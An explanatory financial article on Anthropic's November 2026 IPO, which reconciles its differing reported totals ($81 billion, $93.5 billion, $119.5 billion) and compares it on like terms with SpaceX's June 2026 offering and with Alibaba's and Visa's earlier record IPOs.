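# Anthropic's 2026 IPO compared with the largest US stock offerings

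## How the size of a stock offering is measured

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the general public in November 2026. On 10 November it set out a plan to raise up to $64.4 billion, which would have ranked second among all such offerings, behind the $75 billion that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had raised in June. The deal then grew in response to demand. It had raised $93.5 billion when it closed on 20 November, making it the largest such offering.

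The $93.5 billion figure comes from Anthropic's statement on the closing (Anthropic, 2026), which also contains a total of $119.5 billion. A day earlier, the Associated Press had reported $81 billion in a story that Marketplace ran as *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). All three figures are correct, but they count different shares. A comparison with SpaceX, Alibaba or Visa is misleading unless it uses the same kind of figure for each company.

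### From filing to closing

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. US law requires a company to register share sales in advance with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The definition in the SEC's *Initial Public Offerings (IPOs)* therefore covers only registered offerings. After an IPO, the shares usually trade on an exchange such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange.

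The company begins by filing a registration statement. The main part of this statement is the prospectus, which sets out the terms of the offering and the company's finances and risks. SEC staff send comments, and the company responds with amended versions. *What's the Deal* (2022), a legal guide to the process, treats this exchange as a large part of the work. The early rounds can happen out of public view. Anthropic filed confidentially in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) by Renaissance Capital, a research firm that specialises in IPOs.

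The company also hires underwriters, the banks that market the offering, buy the shares from the sellers and resell them to investors. In what Fidelity's *IPO Glossary* calls a "firm commitment", the banks buy the shares outright, so they are left with any shares that investors don't buy. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 banks for Anthropic.

Investors first see the terms in a preliminary prospectus. According to Fidelity's *Investing in IPOs and other equity new issue offerings*, it includes the number of shares, who is selling them and the expected range of share prices, which the banks use when they first market the offering. Managers and bankers then give investors a series of presentations, called a roadshow, and the banks learn how many shares investors want and at what price.

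The final price can fall outside the announced range. In *Initial Public Offerings*, a regularly updated set of tables, University of Florida finance professor Ritter (2026) found that only 49% of US IPOs from 1980 to 2025 were priced within their original range. Another 28% were priced below it and 23% above it. The number of shares can also change. An announced size like Anthropic's $64.4 billion is therefore provisional, as is any ranking based on it.

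At pricing, the company and the underwriters agree on one offer price. The SEC declares the registration statement effective, which allows the sale to go ahead, and a final prospectus records the price and the number of shares. The shares then start trading on the exchange. The first-day return is the percentage change from the offer price to the first day's closing price. Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to $97.17, a return of about 17%. That gain goes to the investors who got shares at $83, and the company receives none of it.

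Closing is the last step, when the buyers pay and receive their shares. Pricing and closing typically take place within two weeks of the start of the roadshow, according to *What's the Deal*. Anthropic's registration became effective on 18 November, its shares began trading on the 19th and the sale closed on the 20th.

### One deal, several totals

The usual measure of an IPO's size is its gross proceeds, meaning the money raised before the underwriters' fees and other costs:

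Gross proceeds = number of shares sold × offer price

There is only one offer price. The trouble is all in "number of shares sold".

Harbor Tools is an invented company whose founders, employees and early investors own 200 million shares. It goes public at $20 a share. The company creates and sells 40 million new shares, called primary shares, and keeps the money. Some of the early investors sell 10 million of their own shares, called secondary shares, and the money goes to them. These 50 million shares make up the base offering, which is the shares sold at pricing.

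The underwriters also have an over-allotment option, or greenshoe, which is the right to buy extra shares at the offer price, usually up to 15% of the base offering and typically within 30 days. They can use it to support the share price in early trading, but it affects the size of the offering only if they exercise it. Harbor Tools' underwriters exercise it in full, so the company issues another 7.5 million shares.

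Finally, one of Harbor's suppliers buys 15 million new shares directly from the company, also at $20. This is a concurrent private placement, a sale to chosen investors at the same time as the IPO but separate from it. It relies on an exemption from registration.

| What the total includes | Shares (millions) | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 50 | $1.00 billion |
| Base offering and option | 57.5 | $1.15 billion |
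| Company's proceeds from the base offering | 40 | $0.80 billion |
| Company's proceeds, with the option | 47.5 | $0.95 billion |
| Base offering, option and private placement | 72.5 | $1.45 billion |

Harbor Tools could truthfully announce any of these amounts, though the largest is more than 80% above the smallest. Anthropic's offering can also be measured in several ways. The base offering was 980 million shares, or $81.3 billion. The option raised the total to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Anthropic arrived at $119.5 billion by adding $26.0 billion from a private placement with seven technology companies to the $93.5 billion total.

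The best total depends on the question. To measure how much cash the company raised, add the private placement to the company's own proceeds from the offering. LexisNexis' *Market Standards Trend Report*, which covers London's markets, also leaves out what selling shareholders receive unless it indicates otherwise. For ranking IPOs, it is reasonable to use the base offering with or without the option, provided every company is measured the same way. The $119.5 billion total does not belong in an IPO ranking because it includes $26.0 billion from a sale that was closed to the public.

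### Money raised and company value

Headlines about large IPOs often report both the money raised and the value of the whole company, which are easy to confuse. The money raised depends on the number of shares sold in the offering, while the company's value is based on all its shares.

After its IPO, Harbor Tools has 262.5 million shares: the original 200 million, the 47.5 million new ones from the offering and the 15 million from the private placement. The early investors' 10 million were already part of the original 200 million. Harbor's basic market value is the share price multiplied by the shares outstanding, which is $5.25 billion at $20 a share. Suppose Harbor has also promised its staff stock options and other awards that would create 37.5 million more shares. Including those gives 300 million shares and a fully diluted value of $6 billion. If the stock closes its first day at $24,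 the two values rise to $6.3 billion and $7.2 billion, but Harbor raises no more money.

Ritter uses the basic share count. He includes every class of share and assumes that untraded classes are worth the same per share as the traded class. He values outstanding stock options at zero, a simplification that matters most at companies that pay their staff heavily in stock.

Reports of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading differ by more than the amount it raised. Bhuiyan (2026) reported $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, while Marketplace reported roughly $1.75 trillion, although both used the same closing price of about $97. Dividing each value by that price gives about 13.4 billion shares for the first and 18.0 billion for the second. That difference is too large to be due to rounding. It could arise if one count was basic and the other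 fully diluted, or if one left out a class of shares. Company values are therefore hard to compare unless the share counts are also reported.

### Why published rankings disagree

Sources that agree on the size of each deal may still disagree on which deals to count. For 2025, the SEC's staff counted 374 IPOs, Renaissance Capital counted 202, and Ritter had 90 in his main tables.

| Source | Counting rule | IPOs in 2025 | Money raised |
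|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Includes funds and SPACs | 374 | $70.1 billion |
| Renaissance Capital | Market value of at least $50 million; no closed-end funds or SPACs | 202 | $44.0 billion |
| Ritter | Offer price of at least $5; no funds, SPACs, real estate trusts, banks or depositary receipts | 90 | $39.0 billion |

Most of the difference comes from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shell companies that raise money from the public before looking for a business to buy. The SEC's staff counted 144 of them in 2025, with proceeds of $26.8 billion. Without those and a handful of funds, the SEC's total drops to $43.2 billion, very close to Renaissance Capital's. The SEC's staff and Ritter both use the commercial databases of LSEG and Dealogic, and their totals differ because they measure different things, not because the data are bad.

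These choices can determine whether a comparison is true. Renaissance Capital wrote that SpaceX's $75 billion exceeded the proceeds of all US IPOs in the previous two calendar years combined. That is narrowly true by Renaissance's own count, which puts the two-year total at $73.6 billion, but false by the SEC's, which puts it at $109.3 billion.

Foreign companies cause a different problem because many of them sell American depositary receipts, certificates that trade in the United States and represent shares held abroad. Ritter leaves these out of most of his tables, partly because the American portion may be a small piece of a larger sale elsewhere. 24/7 Wall St. (2017) reported Renaissance Capital's total for 2014 as $85.3 billion, while Ritter's is $42.2 billion. About half of the gap comes from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, which went public in New York that year with a base offering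 of $21.8 billion in depositary shares. Ritter's main series therefore omits the largest US offering before 2026. This is reasonable for a study of average returns, but it makes the series a poor source for the record offering size.

Other lists, such as the Associated Press ranking that Marketplace carried, are worldwide. That ranking has Anthropic and SpaceX at the top, followed by the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix with $26.5 billion and the oil company Saudi Aramco with $25.6 billion. Lists of US offerings exclude Aramco because it listed its shares in Riyadh. SK Hynix came to Nasdaq in July 2026, but its shares had already traded in South Korea for years, so its offering was not an IPO in the strict sense. Dealogic has a separate category, "new listings", that includes both true IPOs and companies' debuts on a second exchange. Ritter excludes second-exchange debuts from his counts and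 has found more than 110 that other databases had wrongly labelled as IPOs.

The over-allotment option can change the order too. Ritter excludes it, though he includes any part of the offering sold to investors abroad. QUODD, a market-data vendor, explains on its help page *Does the IPO share count number include underwriter options?* that it records only the base shares because the underwriters may never use the option. The Associated Press also compared base offerings, $81 billion for Anthropic and $75 billion for SpaceX, which is a fair comparison. But SpaceX's underwriters also had a 15% option, worth about $11 billion, and a list that added it to SpaceX's total while leaving Anthropic at $81.3 billion would put SpaceX back in first place. Aramco and SK Hynix can also trade places, because Aramco's total rises to $29.4 billion with its option.

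Most rankings also don't adjust for inflation. Ritter doesn't adjust his table of yearly proceeds, and news reports seldom adjust their figures. Inflation hardly affects a comparison of two sales five months apart, but it can change rankings that span decades. The Japanese phone company NTT Docomo raised $18.1 billion in 1998, which is about $36 billion in 2026 dollars, enough to move it past both Aramco and SK Hynix into third place worldwide.

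## Anthropic's offering, from a $64.4 billion plan to $93.5 billion raised

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors, slightly more than it later planned to raise on the stock market. The funding round valued the company at $965 billion. That figure included the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), so the investors valued the existing business at $900 billion. The round also put Anthropic's value above OpenAI's for the first time.

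On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) said that it had confidentially submitted a draft of Form S-1, the registration statement that US companies normally use for an IPO. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares, and it said the filing gave it the option to go public after the SEC finished its review, if market conditions allowed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, with the share count and price range left blank.

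### Investors lower their estimates

While those spaces were blank, investors' and reporters' guesses at the value of the whole company fell. In August investors had expected Anthropic to seek about $2 trillion. By the day the prospectus came out, they expected $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that potential investors were discussing $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and a Reuters report that some of them thought $1.5 trillion was too high. Some also doubted that Anthropic could begin its roadshow that week or list its shares in November.

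These estimates are only roughly comparable because none included a share count, but their direction is clear and is usually explained by a fall in the price of AI shares. After the Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections in early November, investors feared stricter regulation of AI and more scrutiny of data centre construction. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that the Nasdaq had fallen 5.5% the week before the roadshow and that nearly $2.5 trillion of market value had been lost in a single session. On 9 November, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, one of Anthropic's main partners, fell more than 4% after its board opened an investigation into reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive.

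The sell-off can't account for the whole decline, because expectations had already dropped by as much as $500 billion before the election. Slower growth at Anthropic may have contributed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. He considered this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thought the company had lost ground to OpenAI over the summer, but he expected growth to pick up again. Anthropic's November filing provided some evidence that it had. The filing put annualised revenue, meaning the current rate of sales extended over a year, at about $81 billion at the end of October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier.

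### The withdrawn draft and the filed range

On Monday 9 November, an Anthropic representative emailed bankers a version of the registration paperwork that offered about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each, which would have raised up to $69.3 billion. A second email told them that the pricing information was wrong and that an updated filing would come later. Reuters saw the emails but could not establish what the error was, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), The Information reported that Anthropic's outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents.

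The next day, Anthropic filed terms for a slightly smaller offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). That was about 42 million fewer shares than in the draft and $2 less at the top of the range, which together lowered the maximum size of the offering by $5 billion. The bottom of the range was still $70. Anthropic may have cut the terms at the last minute because the market was falling, or the draft may just as easily have been an old version that somebody attached by mistake.

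The headline figure comes from the top of the filed range:

825 million shares × $78 = $64.35 billion

At $70 the same shares would have raised $57.75 billion. Neither figure includes the over-allotment option. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, gave the underwriters the right to buy up to 123.75 million more shares, 15% of the base offering. Those shares were worth another $9.65 billion at $78, so without any change in its terms the plan could have raised $74.0 billion, just short of the $75 billion in SpaceX's base offering.

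According to the same filing, each Class A share, the kind on sale to the public, has one vote. A single Class F share, owned by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders set up, has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic created the trust to help balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Neither the Class F share nor the trust's shares carry any claim on profits.

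### Why the range was low, and why the price rose

At $78 a share, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.4 trillion, counting stock options and restricted shares. With the same share count, the summer's $2 trillion figure would have meant about $110 a share. In *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, Dina (2026) called the price range "a climbdown".

Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that asking for less than people expected "allows investors to 'bid up' the IPO". A company that starts low can collect many orders and then raise its price, whereas one that starts high and has to cut risks scaring off its remaining investors. Others thought even the low range was expensive. Varun Datta, founder of the investment firm Truth Ventures, told Reuters that the price already reflected much of the success Anthropic might go on to have.

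Anthropic did not change the terms during the roadshow. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, still listed 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and a base offering of 980 million shares. It also filed a second registration statement that day under the SEC's Rule 462(b), which companies use to register additional securities for an offering already under way.

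| Date | Terms | Shares (millions) | Price | Gross proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Draft, withdrawn | about 867 | $70–80 | up to $69.3 billion |
| 10 November | Filed plan | 825 | $70–78 | up to $64.4 billion |
| 17 November | Filed plan, unchanged | 825 | $70–78 | up to $64.4 billion |
| 18 November | Base offering at pricing | 980 | $83 | $81.3 billion |
| 20 November | Closing, with the option | 1,127 | $83 | $93.5 billion |

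Anthropic priced its shares 6% above the top of the range and sold 19% more of them than planned. Selling more shares usually requires a lower price, so investors must have wanted far more stock than the original terms offered.

It is harder to say whether the range was deliberately low, as Zell's remark implies, or whether investors changed their minds during the week. The news gave them little reason to. On the day of pricing, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) described the AI boom as still in a period of uncertainty, and cited a leadership shake-up at Nvidia and public hostility to data centres. That favours Zell's explanation but doesn't prove it. But Anthropic's faster October growth was new information, and investors may have needed the roadshow to digest it. Either way, the resistance to a high valuation was weaker than it had looked. *Anthropic prices its IPO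 at $83 per share* (Associated Press, carried by Scripps News, 2026) put the company's value at the offer price at $1.5 trillion, a figure some investors had reportedly rejected as too high about ten days before.

### Where the extra $29.2 billion came from

The final total is a matter of two multiplications:

980 million shares × $83 = $81.34 billion

147 million option shares × $83 = $12.20 billion

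Together they make $93.54 billion.

The result was $29.2 billion more than the $64.35 billion plan, and the increase has three parts.

| Source of the increase | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price on the original shares | 825 million × $5 | $4.1 billion |
| Shares added to the base offering | 155 million × $83 | $12.9 billion |
| Over-allotment option | 147 million × $83 | $12.2 billion |
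| Total | | $29.2 billion |

The higher price accounts for only about a seventh of the increase. That fraction excludes the 155 million added shares, which also sold for $5 more than the top of the range. Counting that $5 as a price effect would move about $0.8 billion from the second row to the first, but the first would still be much smaller than either of the other two.

Comparing $64.4 billion with $93.5 billion overstates the offering's growth, at 45%, because only the second figure includes the option. The plan had an option too. The offering grew from $64.35 billion to $81.34 billion without the option, and from $74.0 billion to $93.5 billion with it. Both increases are 26%, because the option was 15% of the base each time, and 26% is the better measure of how much demand enlarged the deal.

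Whether the banks used the option also depended on the share price after the offering was priced. Underwriters commonly sell more shares than the base offering contains and must then buy the extra shares. If the market price falls below the offer price, they can buy them on the exchange, which supports the price, and leave the option unused. If the market price rises, it's cheaper to buy them from the company. Under the terms in Anthropic's filings, the banks had 30 days to buy the shares at the offer price less their discount. With the shares trading well above $83 on 19 November, the banks bought all 147 million by the closing the next day.

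### Who received the money

Anthropic sold 1,103,351,354 shares and received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion, before fees. Existing stockholders sold the other 23,648,646 shares (2.1% of the offering), worth about $1.96 billion at the offer price.

The selling stockholders' share count stayed the same from the 10 November plan through pricing and closing. When demand allowed a bigger sale, the company issued all 155 million added base shares and all 147 million option shares. The selling stockholders gained only from the higher price, which brought them about $118 million more than the top of the range would have. The larger deal raised more cash for Anthropic but spread its ownership across more shares.

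The split also explains why reported figures for the base offering differ. Oreskovic reported that Anthropic would raise roughly $79.4 billion, or as much as $92 billion with the option, while other outlets reported $81 billion for the base offering. The $79.4 billion covers only the 956 million base shares that the company itself sold, so it is correct for Anthropic's cash from the base offering but $2 billion too low for the size of the IPO.

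Board members and entities related to them planned to buy up to $303 million of shares, Dina reported. That is less than half of 1% of the original $64.4 billion plan.

### The $26 billion private placement

Alongside the IPO, Anthropic sold 313,253,007 shares of a different class, Class N, for about $26.0 billion. The seven buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They invested different amounts. An equal split would have been about $3.7 billion each, and Dina cited a Reuters report that TSMC would invest no more than $1 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

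Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public bought, but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's filings describe the holders as mainly strategic business partners. This lets suppliers and partners own a large stake without a say in how the company is run. If a holder sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to voting Class A shares.

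The partners agreed to pay the same price as the public and committed a fixed $26 billion. That would have bought about 333 million shares at $78 each, but at $83 it bought about 313 million. Strong demand for the IPO therefore meant that the partners got fewer shares, while the placement raised the same amount.

Some reports added the placement to the offering. Dina wrote that it lifted "the total raise to as much as $90.4B", which is the $64.4 billion plan plus the $26 billion placement. That figure is easy to confuse with the $93.5 billion that the IPO eventually raised by itself. Dina also called the seven companies "cornerstone investors", a term that usually means investors who promise in advance to buy part of an IPO, and whose purchases count towards its total. Anthropic sold these shares outside the IPO, so they did not count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to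 $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026) more precisely described the placement as separate and conditional.

The legal difference is that Anthropic did not register the Class N shares with the SEC. The commercial difference is that a supplier may buy shares partly to keep a customer, while most investors in an IPO just want the shares to rise in value. Google bought Class N shares and was also one of the companies that had agreed to sell Anthropic computing capacity, so its purchase is weaker evidence of what the shares were worth than a pension fund's order would be.

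Ignoring the $26 billion altogether would still be odd, since it arrived at the same time and price as the rest, and Anthropic can spend it in the same way. Adding it to the company's part of the IPO gives $117.6 billion, the cash Anthropic raised in November before fees. Oreskovic rounded this to $118 billion. The $119.5 billion in Anthropic's closing statement also includes the $1.96 billion that went to the selling stockholders.

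### What the money is for

Anthropic did not need the money to cover past losses. It reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Oreskovic explained that most of the loss came from the accounting treatment of its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When a company's value rises, the shares its lenders could receive are worth more, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid nothing. Mowshowitz found that cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, at $3.9 billion. By his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion.

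Anthropic's larger expenses are still to come. Oreskovic wrote that the offering would help the company stay ahead of its rivals and invest in computing infrastructure to train its models. That description is his own, but it fits the commitments in the prospectus. In late October, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and predicted that the company would need more. Two weeks later Dina, citing the updated filing, put them at nearly $900 billion, with partners including Amazon and Google.

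Although the IPO is the largest on record, the $117.6 billion from it and the placement would cover only about 13% of the $900 billion in purchases that Anthropic has agreed to make. Adding the $131 billion that the company already had brings the total to about $249 billion, or 28%, before fees and any spending since. Anthropic does not need the full $900 billion at once, because contracts of this kind usually spread payments over several years. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, lenders or further sales of stock.

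## Anthropic and SpaceX compared on the same terms

SpaceX also needed money for computing when it went public in June 2026. Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists AI computing infrastructure first among the uses for the money, followed by rockets and launch sites, then satellites, with anything left over for general corporate purposes. In the first quarter of 2026, AI already accounted for $7.7 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending.

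SpaceX was also shorter on cash than Anthropic, which still had most of the money it had raised privately. SpaceX's operations generated about $1 billion in the first quarter, and its cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion. $75 billion would cover about 22 months of capital spending at that quarter's rate, and probably less, because the rate had more than doubled in a year.

### What SpaceX sold

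SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each:

555,555,555 × $135 = $74,999,999,925

That is $75 short of $75 billion. SpaceX evidently chose the amount first, divided it by $135 and dropped the fraction of a share.

All the shares were new, so the whole $75 billion, before fees, went to SpaceX rather than to existing holders. The underwriters also had an over-allotment option to buy another 83,333,333 shares from SpaceX, equal to 15% of the base offering and worth $11.25 billion at $135 each.

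Anthropic sold far more shares than SpaceX at a lower price, but share count and price don't mean much on their own. SpaceX had split its stock five for one in May. Without the split, its offering would have been about 111 million shares at $675.

Buyers of SpaceX stock got little say in the company. Each Class A share, the kind on sale, has one vote, while each Class B share has ten. Musk owned most of the Class B shares and would have 82.4% of the votes after the offering. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's public shareholders are outvoted too, but the co-founders' company and the Long-Term Benefit Trust divide control. Musk's shares also give him a large claim on SpaceX's profits, unlike the special shares that control Anthropic.

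The same ten banks, headed by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had the senior roles in both offerings.

### How SpaceX set its price

SpaceX seems to have decided late to use a single price. Its 1 June filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), still had blanks for the ends of a price range. Two days later, the company replaced them with one expected price, $135. Quartz (2026) pointed out that most US offerings use a range.

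The roadshow began on 4 June, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026). A week later, SpaceX confirmed the same price and number of shares in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Trading began on 12 June, and the sale closed on 15 June.

SpaceX offered its shares at a fixed price, which most investors accepted, rather than a price range that would have let them help set the price. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX raises $75B in largest IPO ever, Japan gets $2.2B*, reported orders for more than four times the shares available, or over $300 billion. That figure probably overstates demand, because investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. Even so, most companies with that many orders would at least consider charging more.

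SpaceX had left itself room to raise the price. The European version of its prospectus, *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), gave a maximum price of $162, 20% above $135. At $162 the same shares would have raised $90 billion, or $103.5 billion with the option. Anthropic could not have matched either total in November, so it owes its record partly to SpaceX's decision not to raise the price. No one knows how much of the demand would have remained at $162, since SpaceX marketed the shares only at $135.

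A fixed price may have made the offering easier to sell to individuals. In Australia, for example, people had to complete an application form before the offer closed, and the fixed price gave them a good idea of what they would pay.

Anthropic changed both its price and its share count in response to demand, while SpaceX kept its original terms. If Anthropic had kept its original terms too, its offering would have been much smaller than SpaceX's.

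### The two offerings side by side

At the top of its price range, Anthropic's planned offering was worth $64.35 billion, or 86% of SpaceX's $75 billion. The ratio is the same with both over-allotment options included, at $74.0 billion and $86.25 billion. When Anthropic's IPO was priced, it was more than 8% larger than SpaceX's.

| Measure | SpaceX | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
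| Offer price | $135 | $83 | – |
| Shares in the base offering | 555.6 million | 980.0 million | – |
| Base offering | $75.00 billion | $81.34 billion | 8.5% |
| Over-allotment option | $11.25 billion | $12.20 billion | 8.5% |
| Base offering and option | $86.25 billion | $93.54 billion | 8.5% |
| Sold by existing holders | none | $1.96 billion | – |
| Company's proceeds from the base offering | $75.00 billion | $79.38 billion | 5.8% |
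| Company's proceeds, with the option | $86.25 billion | $91.58 billion | 6.2% |

The lead is the same with and without the options because each option was 15% of its base offering and the underwriters used both in full.

SpaceX published a slightly lower total: *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives "gross proceeds" of about $85.7 billion. Anthropic's lead over that figure is about 9%. But SpaceX also reported selling 638,888,888 shares, which come to $86.25 billion at $135 each.

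The missing $0.55 billion is most likely the underwriters' fee, though SpaceX did not explain the figure. The banks had agreed to take no fee on the option shares, so the fee would be about 0.7% of the $75 billion base offering, which is plausible for so large a deal. Anthropic specified at closing that its $93.5 billion was a total before fees, so the fair comparison is with SpaceX's total before fees, $86.25 billion. On that basis, Anthropic raised 8.5% more.

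Anthropic also raised more than SpaceX for the company itself, though the gap is smaller on this measure because about 2% of Anthropic's offering came from existing stockholders. Fees are unlikely to change the order. If SpaceX kept $85.7 billion after fees, Anthropic would have had to pay its banks more than $5.9 billion, or 6.4% of its own proceeds, to end up with less.

Anthropic's $26.0 billion private placement with its seven technology partners makes the gap in cash raised much wider. It brought the company's November total to $117.6 billion, 36% more than SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX reported no similar placement when it priced or closed its IPO.

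### When Anthropic took the record

News organisations reported a new record before the money had arrived. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), a Reuters story with its headline figure in Singapore dollars, described Anthropic as "eclipsing SpaceX's offering". The Associated Press story in Marketplace on 19 November also called it the biggest IPO ever. Both stories were right if only the base offerings are compared.

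But SpaceX's underwriters had used their option in June, and SpaceX's final total was $86.25 billion. On 19 November Anthropic was $4.9 billion short of that. Anthropic's underwriters had to buy at least 59 million of the 147 million option shares, about 40%, for its total to pass SpaceX's. For the company's own proceeds to pass SpaceX's as well, they had to buy about 83 million, or 56%.

The banks bought all the shares covered by their option, and Anthropic announced this at the closing on 20 November. If the share price had dropped below $83 on the first day and the banks had left the option unused, both companies could have claimed the record, Anthropic for the larger base offering and SpaceX for the larger final total.

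*Anthropic IPO* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, put Anthropic ahead of SpaceX using a different measure. It reported $107.3 billion for the base offering and private placement combined, which exceeded SpaceX's final total only because it included the placement.

A similar mismatch had gone largely unnoticed in June. Quartz compared SpaceX's $75 billion with Saudi Aramco's record of $29.4 billion, and Dina's article described SpaceX's offering as 2.5 times as large. Aramco's figure included its option, but SpaceX's did not. Counted the same way, SpaceX's offering was 2.9 times as large, so the mistake could not change the ranking. In November, a similar mistake could change it because Anthropic's lead over SpaceX was smaller than a 15% option.

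### Who was allowed to buy

In a US IPO, the underwriters decide who gets shares, and large funds usually receive most of them. Individual (retail) investors often have to buy later on the exchange, where the price may already be higher. SpaceX made an unusual effort to let retail investors buy at the offer price.

SpaceX opened the sale to individuals in Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, and aimed it only at professional investors in the rest of the European Economic Area. It also used its European prospectus for a public offer in Switzerland. On 4 June it opened an offer to individuals in the United Kingdom, according to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026). It prepared separate documents for Australia and Japan, and filed a prospectus with the regulators of every Canadian province and territory.

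Some of these groups have figures attached:

| Buyers | Kind of figure | Shares (millions) | Value at $135 | Share of base offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals in Europe, outside the UK | Maximum | 55.6 | $7.5 billion | 10% |
| Employees and people chosen by SpaceX's executives | Maximum | 27.8 | $3.75 billion | 5% |
| Individuals in Japan | Amount bought | about 16.3 | $2.2 billion | 2.9% |

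These rows don't add up to a total for individual investors, because two are upper limits and the table leaves out Americans, Canadians, Australians and the British. The only completed sale in the table is the Japanese one, which Dina reported. SpaceX named three securities firms, Mizuho, Rakuten and SBI, as places to get the Japanese prospectus. Japanese individuals alone bought $2.2 billion of SpaceX stock, more than Anthropic's existing stockholders sold in its whole IPO.

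SpaceX reserved the employees' portion at the offer price for staff and for anyone its executives picked. Any shares they bought reduced the number available to the general public. These buyers were also exempt from the lock-up, the usual promise by insiders not to sell for a set period after an IPO, so they could sell as soon as trading began. Ordinary buyers could also sell immediately, but they couldn't count on getting any shares.

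Anthropic's offering looks geographically narrower than SpaceX's. Anthropic described no separate public offers in other countries when it priced or closed its IPO. Americans could still buy at $83 if their brokers received shares to pass on. SpaceX clearly invited individuals in more countries to buy, but neither company gave an overall figure for individuals in its pricing or closing announcement, so we can't conclude that SpaceX sold them a larger part of its deal.

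The largest block of Anthropic stock with named buyers was the $26.0 billion private placement, almost 12 times what Japanese individuals spent on SpaceX stock. The Japanese purchases count towards SpaceX's IPO total, even though they took place abroad, because they were part of a public offering. The placement was not part of one, so it does not count towards Anthropic's total.

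## Alibaba, Visa and the earlier large US offerings

All the shares sold in SpaceX's IPO were new, as were 98% of those sold in Anthropic's. In the largest US offerings before 2026, most of the money went to existing owners. When Alibaba set the US record in 2014, its existing shareholders sold more stock than the company did. Visa, the previous record holder, sold only new shares in 2008 but spent most of the money buying out the banks that owned it. In General Motors' 2010 offering, the US Treasury and other owners sold $18 billion of common stock, and the company received none of that money.

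These offerings therefore rank in one order by total size and in another by the money that reached the company.

### Alibaba, 2014

Alibaba priced its IPO on 18 September 2014, and its shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange the next day. According to its pricing statement (Alibaba Group, 2014), the base offering was 320,106,100 American depositary shares, each representing one ordinary share, at $68 each, or $21.77 billion in total. The underwriters fully exercised their option to buy another 48,015,900 shares, 15% of the base. Alibaba announced on 22 September that this brought the total to $25.03 billion (Alibaba Group, 2014).

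Less than half of that went to Alibaba. Alibaba Group's *Significant Acquisition And Equity Transactions*, a note to the company's accounts, gives the number of shares that the company and the existing holders each sold. At $68 a share, the money divides as follows:

| Seller | Base offering | Option | Total | Part of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $8.37 billion | $1.78 billion | $10.15 billion | 41% |
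| Yahoo | $8.28 billion | $1.24 billion | $9.52 billion | 38% |
| Other holders | $5.12 billion | $0.25 billion | $5.37 billion | 21% |
| Total | $21.77 billion | $3.27 billion | $25.03 billion | 100% |

Alibaba received $10.0 billion from its offering after fees and expenses. It planned to use the money for "general corporate purposes", a term broad enough to cover almost any business spending.

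The American internet company Yahoo, an early investor, made nearly as much from the IPO as Alibaba did. Yahoo (2014) reported $9.4 billion before tax from its 140 million shares. The shares sold for $9.52 billion, and the difference is probably the underwriters' fee.

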